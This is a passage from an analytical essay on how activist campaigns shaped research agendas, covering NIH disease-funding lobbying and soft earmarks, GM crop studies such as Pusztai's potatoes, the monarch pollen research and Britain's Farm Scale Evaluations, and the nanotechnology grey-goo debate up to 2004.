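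After activists protested against the weak early response to AIDS, it came to receive more research money than any other disease. Advocates for other diseases divided each disease's research budget by the number of people it killed, and complained that they were getting fewer "dollars per death" than AIDS. Congress pressed NIH to match its spending more closely to the number of deaths from each disease, although NIH officials preferred to base funding on scientific promise, according to Medical Xpress' *Patient-led advocacy has changed how US government funds medical research* (2012).

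A disease with a research budget of $100 million and 10,000 deaths a year receives $10,000 per death. If a new drug then saves nine-tenths of the patients, the figure rises to $100,000 and the disease looks overfunded. Illnesses that disable people without killing them look overfunded from the start. This measure has nevertheless outlasted the campaigns that made it popular. In January 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was still faulting NIH for not aiming its budget at the diseases that cause the most death and suffering. In *Taking Stock*, the economist Bhaven Sampat reviewed the evidence on this complaint and judged that NIH spending broadly follows the burden of disease, although the result depends on how one measures the burden.

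Some diseases gained less funding than their death tolls would suggest. Mic's *Want National Institutes Of Health Research Funding?* reported that lung and liver cancer, which people associate with smoking and drinking, received smaller annual increases than Best's model predicted from their mortality and advocacy. Pancreatic cancer was also at a disadvantage because its patients often die before they can tell their stories to anyone in Congress.

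### New money or other patients' money

Best (2019), in *Budget Battles*, found that lobbying for one disease rarely took money from another. Campaigns did best in years when the NIH budget was growing, so the money they won was mostly new to medical research. Lung cancer could therefore fall behind diseases with better-connected advocates without losing any funding. Critics who had expected rival disease groups to stall the growth of the whole budget were wrong, at least for this period.

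The extra money for medical research may have come from other federal programmes. Best found that when medical research competed for federal money, it won out over programmes that were more redistributive and more controversial. Any loss may therefore have fallen on the people those programmes served, which a comparison of diseases alone would not show.

Best's conclusion also depends on the research budget. Hughes, a journalist writing in *Nature Medicine* in 2013, described disease lobbying as a zero-sum game now that research budgets were shrinking. Best had raised the same possibility a year earlier, since her data stopped before most of the decline.

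Foreign funders may also react to changes in American funding. Kyle, Ridley and Zhang studied funding for infectious and parasitic diseases between 2007 and 2014, about half of which came from the American government. When American funding for a disease rose by 10 per cent, governments and foundations elsewhere cut theirs by 2 to 3 per cent. At those proportions, cuts abroad would offset about a quarter of any extra money a patient group won in Washington.

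### Soft earmarks

Best's figures show that money followed lobbying, but not how. The route is not obvious, because NIH was set up to keep politicians away from individual grants. Most of its money goes to projects that scientists devise themselves and panels of other scientists score. Disease groups nonetheless found ways to influence its spending. Sampat repeats the story of a congressman who heard that NIH had an institute of microbiology and asked whether anybody had ever died of microbiology. In 1955 Congress renamed it the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases.

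*Can Private Money Buy Public Science?* (2015), by Hegde and Sampat, examines a subtler method, the soft earmark. The report that Congress publishes with a spending bill may urge NIH to support research on a particular disease. Unlike an ordinary earmark, this request specifies no amount of money. NIH can respond by inviting proposals on the disease, so that scientists who work on it compete for grants with each other rather than with researchers from all of medicine.

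Hegde and Sampat followed 955 diseases from 1998 to 2008. They called the diseases rare, though the sample included Parkinson's disease and multiple sclerosis. They compared each disease with itself in other years, to exclude the effects of permanent traits such as how frightening it is, and adjusted for changes that affected all diseases in a given year. When lobbying for a disease doubled, it received on average about 0.17 more soft earmarks the next year. Each additional earmark was in turn associated with roughly 18 per cent more money through grants for which NIH had invited proposals. For projects that scientists had proposed unprompted, the increase was about 5 per cent, too small to distinguish from chance. After accounting for earmarks, they found no further connection between lobbying and either kind of grant.

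The invited grants make up less than a third of NIH's total, so at most that share was open to this kind of influence. The actual influence was smaller. NYU Stern's *New Research Finds that Special Interest Lobbying Does Influence NIH Research Funding* put the effect of lobbying and earmarks at 3 to 15 per cent of the agency's new spending on rare diseases.

Hegde and Sampat also doubted that the influence did harm. Groups lobbied more when more people were dying of their disease, and lobbying was more likely to coincide with a change in funding when the science was promising. They counted a jump in publications as one sign of promise, such as the rise in papers on gastrointestinal stromal tumours from 6 in 2003 to 311 in 2006. A lobbyist who tells Congress about such an advance may be giving it useful information. But a growing literature is an imperfect sign of promise, because earlier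 lobbying may have helped to secure funding for it.

Part of the difference from Best's results comes from what each study counted. She included the Defense Department's programme, which Congress created and directs, whereas Hegde and Sampat looked only at NIH, where scientific panels rather than Congress direct most of the money. Her period began with the major AIDS and breast cancer campaigns, and theirs began after them. Her 53 diseases included the biggest killers, for which even a modest percentage change in funding is a large sum. Only about fifty groups lobbied for research on any of Hegde and Sampat's 955 diseases, so most of those diseases probably had no lobbyist. Stigma may explain why the studies disagree about distortion, since many rare diseases are inherited and people don't blame patients for them as they blame smokers for lung cancer.

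### Cause

Neither study can show that lobbying caused the increases. A discovery may persuade patients to lobby for research and also persuade NIH to fund it, in which case NIH would have spent more even without the lobbying. Looking at funding in the year after the lobbying doesn't solve this, because both may be responses to the same discovery. Comparing a disease with itself over time doesn't solve it either, because that accounts only for features of the disease that stay the same.

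Research funding may also lead to lobbying. In one of Hegde and Sampat's calculations, diseases that received more NIH grants in one year saw slightly more lobbying the next, though the link weakened when they allowed for general trends. One would expect such a link if grants create researchers and patient groups with funding to defend.

Separating cause from coincidence requires something that changes research funding for reasons unrelated to the disease. For American spending as a whole, Kyle and colleagues used changes in the membership of the congressional committees that set budgets. When members from states or districts with big research universities join or leave those committees, the government changes how much it spends on the diseases those universities study. Judging by Sampat's review of work up to 2025, nobody has yet done the equivalent for lobbying. He thought research on how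 NIH targets its money had made less progress than research on the value of its grants or on peer review.

Even if researchers could soundly estimate how patient campaigns affected funding, they would find it hard to identify who lost out. Research on one disease often helps another. By a rough calculation that Sampat cites, about half of the private patents resulting from NIH funding concern diseases outside the main area of the institute that paid. Researchers would also need NIH's records of rejected applications to find out which project went unfunded when Congress favoured another, and NIH has opened those records to only a few people.

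## Genetically modified crops, 1998 to 2005

Unlike most patient groups, opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops faced companies with a product to sell, in this case seed. Genetic engineers had learned to move genes between species, and in the mid-1990s American farmers began planting two main kinds of crop made this way. Bt crops carry a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* that makes them produce an insecticide. Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a weedkiller that destroys most other plants, so farmers can spray the whole field while the crop is growing.

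Some campaigners feared that a few corporations would control the world's seed through patents, or that farming would become even more industrial. Others wanted shoppers to be able to avoid GM food, or worried about health and wildlife. Abby Kinchy, one of the sociologists who developed the idea of scientization, told Vassar Quarterly's *Politics of the Plate* (2013) that food safety was "only one part of the story". Funders and regulators acted mainly on the objections that biologists could test.

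| Objection | What followed by 2005 |
|---|---|
| GM food may harm health | Scrutiny of one rat-feeding experiment, and official advice to consider longer ones |
| Insecticide in the crop may kill other insects | Coordinated field studies in the United States and Canada |
| New weedkillers may leave wildlife short of food | Britain's Farm Scale Evaluations |
| GM plants may spread into other farmers' crops | Measurements of how far pollen travels and how long seed survives |
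| Shoppers may be unable to avoid GM food | Argument over how much GM material a non-GM crop may contain |
| Farming will become more industrial | Indirect evidence from the Farm Scale Evaluations |
| Patents give companies control of seed | Lawsuits, notably in Canada |

### Pusztai's potatoes

The British dispute over the health effects of GM crops began with an experiment that the government, through the Scottish Office, was already funding. Arpad Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, was feeding rats potatoes that contained a snowdrop gene. The gene produces a lectin, a protein that can protect plants against insects. In August 1998 Pusztai said in a television interview that rats fed the GM potatoes had stunted growth and defective immune systems. The institute suspended him and said he had become "muddled" over experiments that had not taken place, according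 to Farmers Weekly's *Review of work of GM scientist* (1999).

The following spring, six anonymous specialists examined the data for the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. Its *Review of data on possible toxicity of GM potatoes* (1999) describes rats that ate potatoes for either 10 or 110 days. Pusztai compared the GM potatoes with ordinary potatoes, some plain and some with the lectin added. If only the GM potatoes did harm, the cause would be the genetic modification itself and not the lectin. That would have cast doubt on every GM food.

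The reviewers found that the comparison could not support such a conclusion. The GM potatoes contained almost 20 per cent less protein than the ordinary ones, so Home Office rules meant to prevent starvation required the team to give extra protein to the rats on GM potatoes in the long trial. An inadequate supplement could have caused the differences. The team also spread a small number of animals over several diets, which makes chance differences more likely. As far as the reviewers could tell, the people taking the measurements knew which rats had eaten which potatoes.

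The review advised that "no conclusions should be drawn" from the work. The government's Committee on Toxicity (1999) also thought the experiments could not define the potatoes' effect on rats, but said they indicated what future research would need. When Pusztai and a colleague, Stanley Ewen, published some of the results in *The Lancet* that October, the Royal Society objected again. Its president pointed out that no group of rats had eaten ordinary potatoes with the protein reduced to match, according to edie's *Royal Society criticises Lancet publication of GM research*. Richard Horton, the journal's editor, said publication did not vindicate Pusztai's earlier claims but the findings deserved further attention.

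Pusztai's critics agreed with one of his complaints, that there was very little research proving GM food safe. He told a parliamentary committee that this was why he had compared the public to guinea pigs, The Independent (1999) reported. The Royal Society had already recommended in September 1998 that a new supervisory body consider whether regulators needed long-term feeding studies, and it repeated the advice after reviewing his data. It also described a better experiment, with many strains of potato and enough animals to detect an effect, and warned that the tests would be numerous and extremely complex.

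Neither the Royal Society nor the committee could pay for such an experiment. The official response established that Pusztai had not shown harm, but left open whether anyone had looked for it properly. Campaigners again demanded longer feeding trials after 2012.

### Monarchs and maize pollen

John Losey, an entomologist at Cornell University, found the best-known evidence against GM crops while studying a different question. He had a grant from the US Department of Agriculture to find out whether weeds in Bt maize fields could shelter the European corn borer, the pest that Bt maize is designed to kill. According to the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology's *Three Years Later*, he noticed how much milkweed grew in the fields. Monarch butterfly caterpillars eat only milkweed, and the wind blows maize pollen onto it.

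Losey dusted milkweed leaves with Bt maize pollen until they looked as heavily coated as leaves from a maize field, then put five young monarch caterpillars on each of five leaves. After four days, 11 of the 25 had died. No caterpillars died on leaves with ordinary pollen or no pollen. He published the result in *Nature* in May 1999. The experiment showed that Bt pollen could kill monarchs, but not how many it killed outdoors, because Losey had judged the amount of pollen by eye and the caterpillars had nothing else to eat.

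The EPA regulates Bt crops as pesticides. It approved the first Bt maize in 1995 after tests on birds, honeybee larvae, earthworms, ladybirds and other animals, but had not required tests on monarchs. The agency assumed that the toxin would harm monarchs but that they would rarely be in maize fields. Nobody had checked the second assumption, which proved wrong when field workers later found many monarch eggs on milkweed growing among the maize.

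Campaigners used the paper to seek publicity. Greenpeace members dressed as monarch butterflies collapsed in front of the US Capitol. Margaret Mellon of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, said that her organisation had called reporters for days because "without media attention we knew nothing would be done".

Some research would probably have been done without the campaign. Two scientists at Iowa State University had presented a similar finding in March 1999. Companies had passed it on to EPA, as the law required, and the agency talked to them about the need for more research. That summer the companies paid for field studies. The campaign had more effect on who controlled the research and whether people believed it than on whether it was done.

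Biotechnology companies had paid for about 60 per cent of the work presented at a meeting near Chicago in November 1999. Before the scientists had spoken, a trade association issued a press release saying they were likely to conclude that Bt maize did not endanger monarch butterflies. A *New York Times* reporter asked the scientists whether they agreed, and some did not. The episode confirmed campaigners' suspicions about industry-funded research.

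The Department of Agriculture and the companies then put $100,000 each into a shared fund. A committee of Mellon, a Monsanto scientist, two academics and a government official awarded the grants. About 40 scientists from universities, government, companies and environmental groups met in Kansas City in February 2000 to decide what the studies should cover. The first approvals for Bt maize were about to expire, and EPA required companies that wanted to renew them to submit data on monarchs by March 2001.

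The resulting studies relied on the standard risk-assessment principle that a poison's harm to a population depends on how toxic it is and how many animals are exposed to a harmful dose. The Agricultural Research Service's *Butterflies and Bt corn*, a booklet partly funded by industry, explains the steps of the assessment. For the three most common types of Bt maize, caterpillars suffered clear harm only above 1,000 pollen grains per square centimetre of leaf. Milkweed leaves carried about 171 grains on average inside maize fields and about 63 at the edge, and 95 per cent of all sampled leaves had fewer than 600.

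Timing also limited exposure. Maize sheds pollen for only a week or so, and about 15 per cent of young caterpillars in Iowa were feeding then, compared with 62 per cent in Ontario. Many monarchs also breed far from maize. Sears, Hellmich and colleagues (2001) reported in *Impact of Bt corn pollen on monarch butterfly populations*, one of six papers published together that autumn, that farmers had planted Bt varieties on 19 per cent of North America's maize land. They judged the effect of the commercial varieties of the time on monarch populations to be negligible.

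One variety, event 176, was much more dangerous. Its pollen harmed caterpillars at 10 grains per square centimetre, and leaves in maize fields commonly carry more than that. The variety had never covered more than 2 per cent of the maize area, and its maker withdrew it. Karen Oberhauser, a monarch biologist who took part in the studies, thought only luck had kept it rare, since the EPA had let the company plant a great deal of it.

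The scientists also disagreed about anthers, the pollen-producing parts of the plant, which contain much more of the toxin than pollen does. According to the Agricultural Research Service's *Q&A*, ground-up anthers had contaminated the pollen in some laboratory studies and made it look more poisonous than it was. When scientists sieved them out, the harm disappeared. But whole anthers also fall on milkweed, and larger caterpillars might eat them. Oberhauser, Losey and two others asked EPA to renew the approvals for only one year while someone investigated this. In October 2001 the agency renewed the approvals for longer and asked for studies of caterpillars that ate the pollen for ten days.

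Dively, Rose and colleagues (2004), in *Effects on monarch butterfly larvae*, kept caterpillars on leaves with ordinary field levels of Bt pollen, between 122 and 188 grains per square centimetre a day, throughout the period when maize sheds it. On these leaves, 23.7 per cent fewer caterpillars reached adulthood than on leaves with non-Bt pollen. Tests lasting only a few days had therefore missed a substantial effect at doses well below 1,000 grains.

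The total risk was still small because few monarchs were exposed. Quemada (2006), in *Session VI*, reports a conference talk in which Sears put the exposed share of the population at 2.4 per cent. Multiplying this by 23.7 per cent gives an additional death rate of about 0.6 per cent, which would roughly double if farmers doubled the area of Bt maize.

The campaign had a lasting effect on regulation. *EFSA is working to advance the environmental risk assessment* describes how, since 2009, the European Union's food safety authority has used models that combine the toxic dose with the distance from the field to estimate butterfly and moth deaths from Bt pollen.

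The Kansas City priorities all concerned pollen and the places where monarchs might encounter it. The scientists counted milkweed to find out how many caterpillars lived near maize, but did not investigate what would happen if farmers killed the milkweed, which is easier to do with herbicide-tolerant crops. The Agricultural Research Service mentions herbicides only as one of several other threats to monarchs, and neither Losey's experiment nor the protests had drawn attention to herbicides.

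### The Farm Scale Evaluations

In Britain, research centred on herbicides. The main concern about herbicide-tolerant crops was that their weedkillers would kill too many weeds. Weeds feed insects, and birds eat both the insects and the weeds' seeds. British farmers had been sowing more of their cereals in autumn since the 1970s and using stronger herbicides, and farmland wildlife was already declining. The crops grown between cereals, such as oilseed rape, gave broad-leaved weeds their last widespread chance to recover.

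In *Some personal remarks on the Farm Scale Evaluations of GMHT crops*, Squire, one of the scientists who ran the trials, traces the concern about farmland wildlife to English Nature (the government's conservation agency), the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds (RSPB) and independent ecologists. He writes that the wider opposition to GM crops also had "ethical and geopolitical" elements. The government invited bids for a study of farmland wildlife only, and three research institutes began work in April 1999.

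The scientists divided each field in two. The farmer sowed one half with a conventional variety and managed it as usual, and sowed the other with a GM variety, using its matching herbicide as the manufacturer recommended. The halves had much the same soil, weather and history, so a consistent difference between them was probably due to the crop and its herbicide. The team calculated that it needed 60 to 75 fields of each crop to detect such a difference among the natural variation. According to *Automated Discovery of Food Webs from Ecological Data Using Logic-Based Machine Learning*, it ended up with 66 fields of beet, 68 of maize, 67 of spring-sown oilseed rape and 65 of winter-sown oilseed rape, 266 in all.

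*Transgenic crops take another knock* (Giles, 2005) puts the cost of the trials at £6 million. More than 150 people worked on them, counting a million weeds and two million insects.

The results for the spring-sown crops came out in October 2003. In beet and oilseed rape, the GM halves of the fields had fewer weeds and produced fewer weed seeds. Conventional growers of these crops mostly sprayed near sowing time, so weeds that emerged later survived and set seed. The herbicides used with the GM crops killed the later weeds as well. In maize, the GM halves had more weeds because conventional growers relied on triazines, a family of herbicides that left very few weeds alive.

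The results for winter oilseed rape followed in 2005. The new herbicide controlled broad-leaved weeds well but grasses poorly, and the GM halves of the fields had up to two-thirds fewer butterflies and half as many bees. Bayer, which sold the variety in North America, replied that the gap was widest in July, just before harvest, when the crop offers insects little anyway. The company told Giles that it did not intend to apply to sell the variety in Europe.

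Squire described the effects as small compared with the differences in wildlife between crops. Switching from one conventional crop to another could therefore affect wildlife more than switching to a GM variety of the same crop. Supporters of GM crops added that farmers could make up for the lost weeds elsewhere on the farm. Squire doubted that farmers would, since they had not done so when autumn sowing and stronger herbicides arrived.

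In January 2004, the government's advisers on releases of GM organisms concluded that growing GM beet and oilseed rape as in the trials would harm weed populations, and they drew attention to the effect on farmland birds. The committee also formed a subgroup to look at the wider implications for farming, according to FoodNavigator's *GM crops to hit wildlife, says advisory body* (2004).

The trials were a good test of a narrow question, whether managing a GM herbicide-tolerant crop affects a field's plants and invertebrates differently from managing a comparable conventional crop. They did not cover food safety or the ownership of seed. Nor did they test genetic modification as such, because earlier experiments on small plots had found that the inserted trait itself had little or no ecological effect. But people had been arguing for years about whether Britain should accept GM crops, and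 they read the results as an answer. Times Higher Education's *Largest ever GM crop trials deliver inconclusive results* (2003) reported that the trials had failed to show whether the technology was better or worse for the environment. Many headlines were hostile to GM crops, and 114 scientists wrote to the prime minister, Tony Blair, to deplore those headlines.

Protesters who had presumably already made up their minds damaged some of the trial sites. The scientists lost little data, but the damage suggests that no weed count could have met these protesters' objections.

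### Political objections and biological answers

The British sociologist Brian Wynne argued that official bodies assumed people's objections to GM crops were about risk. Once experts had judged the risk to be small, officials could attribute the remaining opposition to ignorance or emotion, and did not have to explain who would benefit from the technology or why the public should want it.

Kinchy, in *Seeds, Science, and Struggle* (2012), makes a similar case from disputes over canola in Canada and maize in Mexico. Regulators treated any argument that went beyond quantifiable risks as an attempt to "politicize" the decision. Biosafety researchers can tell a Canadian farmer how a patented gene got into the farm's canola and whether it harms other plants, but those answers don't solve the legal and financial problem the gene creates for the farmer.

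The opposing argument is that campaigners themselves chose to talk about safety, because regulators would consider nothing else. American campaigners had good reason to think so, because they had seen the economic case against Monsanto's milk hormone fail. On this account, the monarch appealed to campaigners because it gave them an argument that the EPA could not dismiss as politics. Mellon herself wondered whether anyone would have done the science if the monarch had been less beautiful.

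The two arguments are compatible, but neither fits every group. The RSPB wanted to protect birds and sat on the committee that oversaw the British trials. Mellon accepted that the monarch studies were reassuring in some respects, and praised the process behind them as one the government should follow routinely. People who raised safety only as a substitute for another objection would hardly have wanted more such research. Scientization therefore explains the lack of a large programme on seed ownership much better than it explains the large programme on weeds.

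The American rules were also broader than campaigners tended to assume. Under the pesticide law, EPA had to weigh the economic, social and environmental costs and benefits of Bt maize. The agency estimated that the crop was worth between $38 million and $219 million a year to growers. The Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology mentions no similar estimate of economic losses to others, such as farmers selling to customers who refused GM maize, although the law allowed EPA to make one.

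### Conventional crops and the cost of contamination

Regulators required very little research of this kind on conventional farming. Researchers behind the British trials told Giles that nobody had properly investigated the ecological effects of earlier changes, such as the growing use of herbicides, when farmers introduced them. Breeders can produce herbicide-tolerant crops without genetic engineering. Farmers can spray these crops in much the same way, but European rules on GM releases do not apply to them.

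This gap affects how to read the results. GM maize did well in the British trials because farmers had long grown conventional maize with herbicides that killed more weeds. Nobody had demanded a trial of those herbicides. The scientists did not yet know whether the advantage would last once farmers stopped using triazines. In the monarch studies, a common insecticide harmed monarchs in a field of ordinary sweetcorn. Janet Andersen, EPA's head of biological pesticides, thought that chemical pesticides killed far more monarchs than Bt pollen did.

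Still, the campaigns against GM crops produced some of the best data on conventional farming, because half of every British trial field was planted with a conventional crop. Ecologists kept using the data long after the dispute died down, including for *Ecological plasticity governs ecosystem services in multilayer networks*, a study of how species in farmland depend on one another.

Research on the spread of GM plants did not extend to the economic question that made it important. Squire's institute found no distance at which pollen from oilseed rape stopped fertilising other fields, even after several kilometres. The amounts were tiny, and he thought them generally too low to stop farmers growing GM and non-GM rape in the same region, if buyers accepted about 1 per cent impurity. Seed left in the ground was a bigger obstacle. Stray oilseed rape can persist for more than ten years. A field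 often contains about 100 buried seeds per square metre, roughly as many as there are plants in a crop, so if just one per square metre comes up, the next harvest can be 1 per cent impure.

In 2003 the government asked farmers who had grown GM oilseed rape for the trials not to sow ordinary rape in the same fields that year. The scientists could not guarantee that two years had been long enough to bring the GM impurity down to about 1 per cent, let alone the 0.5 per cent that the European Union was considering for plants used in experiments. Squire believed that such a harvest would be perfectly safe to eat, and that the limits were a choice with economic consequences. A farmer who could not sell the crop would lose money, and the scientists' brief did not cover whether the farmer, a neighbour or the seed company should bear that loss.

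## Nanotechnology, 2000 to 2004: runaway replicators leave the agenda

In the 1990s the Canadian campaigner Pat Mooney fought Monsanto over GM plants designed to produce sterile seed. In mid-2002 his organisation, the ETC Group, took up nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Manufacturers were already putting engineered nanoparticles into sunscreens, car parts and tennis balls, and very few scientists had tested whether the particles were poisonous. But people also used the word "nanotechnology" for a much more ambitious proposal, whose author had warned that it could end life on Earth. By the end of 2004 American agencies were paying toxicologists to study nanoparticles, while Britain's leading scientific academies had dismissed the danger of the more ambitious proposal as science fiction. The nearer harm had apparently displaced the catastrophic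 scenario, which more than one group had wanted off the agenda.

### Molecular manufacturing and grey goo

Eric Drexler, an American engineer, described molecular manufacturing in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Tiny machines called assemblers would hold reactive molecules in the right positions to bond, building objects of almost any design from their smallest parts. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so a machine placing a million atoms per second would need about 1.6 billion years to finish the gram. Useful manufacturing would therefore take an immense number of assemblers, which Drexler expected to get by having assemblers build more assemblers.

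Machines that copy themselves would multiply very fast. Drexler imagined an assembler that could make another in 1,000 seconds. The number of machines would double 36 times in ten hours, so one would become 2³⁶, or about 68 billion. ETC Group's *The Big Down* (2003) repeats his estimate that the copies would weigh a ton within a day and outweigh the Earth within two. The arithmetic assumes that every copy finds raw material and energy, which could not last, but machines able to feed on plants and animals could do terrible damage before they ran short, a scenario known as "grey goo".

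Drexler set up the Foresight Institute in California to prepare society for nanotechnology. Its guidelines advised designers to make self-replicating machines dependent on an artificial "vitamin" that does not occur in nature. A wider public heard of the danger in 2000, when Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote about it in an essay on genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Michael Crichton's thriller *Prey* followed in November 2002, as Times Higher Education's *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers* recounts. The publicity had not led to research, and Robert Freitas, who worked on Drexler's ideas, wrote in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* that nobody had yet attempted a systematic assessment of the risks.

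### Four pages out of eighty

The ETC Group had seven employees and a budget of about US$525,000 a year, according to the Taipei Times. In mid-2002 it called for a moratorium on synthetic nanoparticles in laboratories and new products until governments had adopted safe working practices. *The Big Down*, published in January 2003, again called for a moratorium on commercial production. Only four of its 80 pages discussed molecular manufacturing, but it recommended that this work "must not proceed—even in the laboratory" until society had understood and assessed it.

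Taken literally, the recommendation would have stopped the experiments that might have shown whether there was anything to fear. Glenn Reynolds, an American law professor who wrote about nanotechnology policy, told Semiconductor Digest (2003) that it was like a moratorium on faster-than-light travel, because nobody was doing the work. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small group that took molecular manufacturing seriously, warned in a statement on Nanotechnology Now that a ban would drive the research underground.

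The ETC Group probably didn't care much about its demand for a halt to molecular manufacturing. Its press release for the launch left that demand out and mentioned only the moratorium on nanomaterials. Mooney told reporters that his highest priority was a treaty under which governments would evaluate all new technologies. When Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, questioned his strategy of calling for a moratorium, he replied that it "gets people's attention". He feared "green goo", living organisms that engineers had altered to do the work of machines and that then bred out of control, and was not particularly worried about grey goo. However, ETC Group's *Green Goo* (2003), from the same weeks, calls grey goo a plausible outcome.

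At the end of April 2003, newspapers reported that Prince Charles had become concerned about nanotechnology after reading *The Big Down*, and grey goo reached the front pages. Scientists and industry spokesmen ridiculed him. ETC Group's *Nanotech and the Precautionary Prince* pointed out that he had ordered several copies and had presumably also read the other 76 pages, on toxic particles, jobs and monopolies. That summer, ETC Group's *Nanotech Un-gooed!* (2003) accused industry of using grey goo as a "straw man" to avoid discussing nanoparticles. The same newsletter nevertheless described new work on self-copying molecules as a step towards the runaway replicators Drexler had warned about.

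A year later the group had decided that grey goo was a red herring, and said so in a press release, *Nanotech* (2004). It also tried to show that nanotechnology's promoters were keeping the story alive. ETC Group's *Nanotech News in Living Colour* (2004) describes an internet search that found 60 pages on the subject, including *Nature*, *The Economist* and scientists' testimony, but no ETC documents. But the search terms included both "Crichton" and "Prey", so the search would have missed anything written about grey goo before the novel and much of what was written after it.

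### Drexler and Smalley

Drexler's most prominent scientific critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in chemistry for discovering buckyballs, hollow molecules of 60 carbon atoms. The two clashed in *Scientific American* in 2001, and *Chemical & Engineering News* published a longer exchange between them on 1 December 2003.

Smalley had two main objections. An assembler would need several manipulators to control a chemical reaction, but manipulators are themselves made of atoms, so too few would fit into the space where the reaction happens ("fat fingers"). An atom that had bonded to a manipulator might also fail to detach in the right place ("sticky fingers"). Drexler answered that he had never proposed picking up single atoms. His machines would guide whole reactive molecules into position, roughly as enzymes do in living cells. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water,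 which rules out making steel or silicon that way, and that nobody knew a comparable chemistry without water. Drexler said his factories would contain no enzymes and would position molecules mechanically. Smalley ended by accusing Drexler of having "scared our children".

The "fingers" argument is good against a machine that can build anything out of loose atoms. It is weaker against the machines in Drexler's technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992), which would use only a restricted set of materials. Smalley's question about chemistry without water is harder to answer.

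Richard Jones, a British physicist who had read *Nanosystems* closely, wrote in Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* that he had found no obvious errors or violations of physical law in it. But he thought the machines would be far harder to build than their supporters believed, because surfaces stick together strongly at that scale, surrounding molecules constantly jostle everything, and Drexler had left many vital components as "black boxes". Philip Moriarty, another physicist, added that no laboratory had yet carried out even one of the book's basic construction steps. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology thought at the time that a working fabricator was plausible within a decade, but none was built in that time, as Jones had expected.

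Moriarty also remarked that he and Jones were among the few physicists who had read the book. Most of the scientists he met at a workshop on nanoscale chemistry knew nothing of Drexler's work beyond the grey goo mythology. So the widespread view that molecular manufacturing was impossible came partly from people who had not examined it. They could still have been right, but the number of people who held this view is little evidence for it.

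*Bounding an emerging technology* (Kaplan and Radin, 2011) interprets the exchange as more than a scientific disagreement, because whoever defined "nanotechnology" would influence research funding and legislation. According to the paper, magazines positioned between scientific journals and the popular press turned a set of uncertainties into two opposed positions, with Drexler and Smalley as the figureheads. The exchange appeared two days before the main American nanotechnology law took effect, which is consistent with this interpretation. The interpretation also helps explain why the debate settled so little, but it doesn't establish whether Smalley's chemistry was correct.

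### The deleted study

On 9 April 2003 the House Science Committee heard witnesses on a bill to fund nanotechnology. One witness suggested a study of what the technology could eventually do. Asked about dangers, the witnesses named two concerns that did not yet compete with each other: self-replicating systems, though only well into the future, and the unknown biological effects of existing products.

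The House passed the bill on 7 May by 405 votes to 19, after a debate centred on effects on society, according to AIP's *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill* (2003). Its version ordered a study of molecular manufacturing, including the technical barriers and a likely timetable. That autumn, leaders of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry body, told Senator John McCain's staff that this section was troublesome and that the government should concentrate on technologies with market potential in the next 15 years or so. Nathan Tinker, the Alliance's executive vice president, described the approach to the journalist Howard Lovy, and *Molecular Nanotechnology* (Rawstern, 2003) quotes Lovy.

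The final law, the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), ordered a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" is feasible. In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves into a structure without a machine to place them. Chemists had observed this for decades and already knew it was feasible.

Some readers assumed that a politician had confused self-assembly with assemblers. The trade newsletter *TNT Weekly* made that joke but withdrew it a week later, after people close to the bill said the change was deliberate. Mark Modzelewski, who ran the Alliance, mocked the idea that a "devious cabal" had removed the study. Yet Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* quotes him as saying that neither legitimate scientists nor Congress had any interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". He also doubted that the people influencing the new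 study would include molecular manufacturing.

The Alliance's own officer said it asked for the change, which is strong evidence that it did. The evidence that the request decided the matter is weaker, because the account comes from a lobbying organisation with an interest in appearing influential, and nobody from McCain's office has confirmed it. But the final wording did what the Alliance wanted, and Modzelewski's reference to a lack of scientific interest does not explain why Congress ordered a pointless study instead of a difficult one.

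Congress deleted the question of whether anyone could build self-replicating nanoscale machines, but it kept another clause about them. That clause required the National Research Council, which conducts studies for the US government, to consider whether the country needed standards or guidelines for the machines and their release into nature.

The Council's committee included Kathleen Rest of the Union of Concerned Scientists, the campaign group that had publicised the monarch butterfly experiment, according to the National Materials Advisory Board's list of members. In its 2006 report, *A Matter of Size*, the committee went further than the law required and spent four pages on whether machines could manufacture large products by placing molecules. It identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but did not trust them to predict the machines' speed, error rate or efficiency. It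 compared his work with a Russian engineer's 1903 proposal for exploring space by rocket, and recommended funding experiments that could connect the theory to laboratory demonstrations.

### The British report

In June 2003, weeks after the headlines about Prince Charles, the British government commissioned a study from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering. Their working group published *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* on 29 July 2004.

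An annex on grey goo repeats Smalley's two objections and adds two more. George Whitesides, a chemist at Harvard, doubted that an assembler could handle the energy that its reactions would absorb and release. The other objection is that collisions with surrounding molecules would spoil the assembler's aim. The working group concluded that a mechanical self-replicating machine was well beyond current knowledge and that most scientists thought it impossible. In the main text, the group placed fears of grey goo "in the realm of science fiction", citing the absence of evidence in peer-reviewed journals and a retraction by Drexler.

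The last two points are weaker than the physics in the annex. The working group noted that, as far as it knew, no funding agency had supported research on such machines in about twenty years, so the lack of literature was to be expected. Drexler also had not retracted the possibility. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a 2015 review by the American charity evaluator GiveWell for its Open Philanthropy Project, notes that the annex seems to address the all-purpose assembler of 1986, so the annex's criticisms may not apply to Drexler's later designs.

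The working group was much more worried about nanoparticles, although it regarded them as a small part of the field. It wanted immediate research on their effects on health and the environment. It also recommended that British and European law treat nanoparticles and nanotubes as new chemicals, which would require safety tests and labelling (The Register, *Scientists call for nanotech caution*, 2004). The ETC Group called the result "a good start" in its *UK Report* (2004). Prince Charles had moved in the same direction, and that summer he spoke of a possible disaster like thalidomide, a drug that had caused birth defects, according to Physics World. In the United States, the National Toxicology Program had already begun a $3 million project on nanoparticles, and the Environmental Protection Agency had begun a $4 million one.

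### Drexler changes the subject

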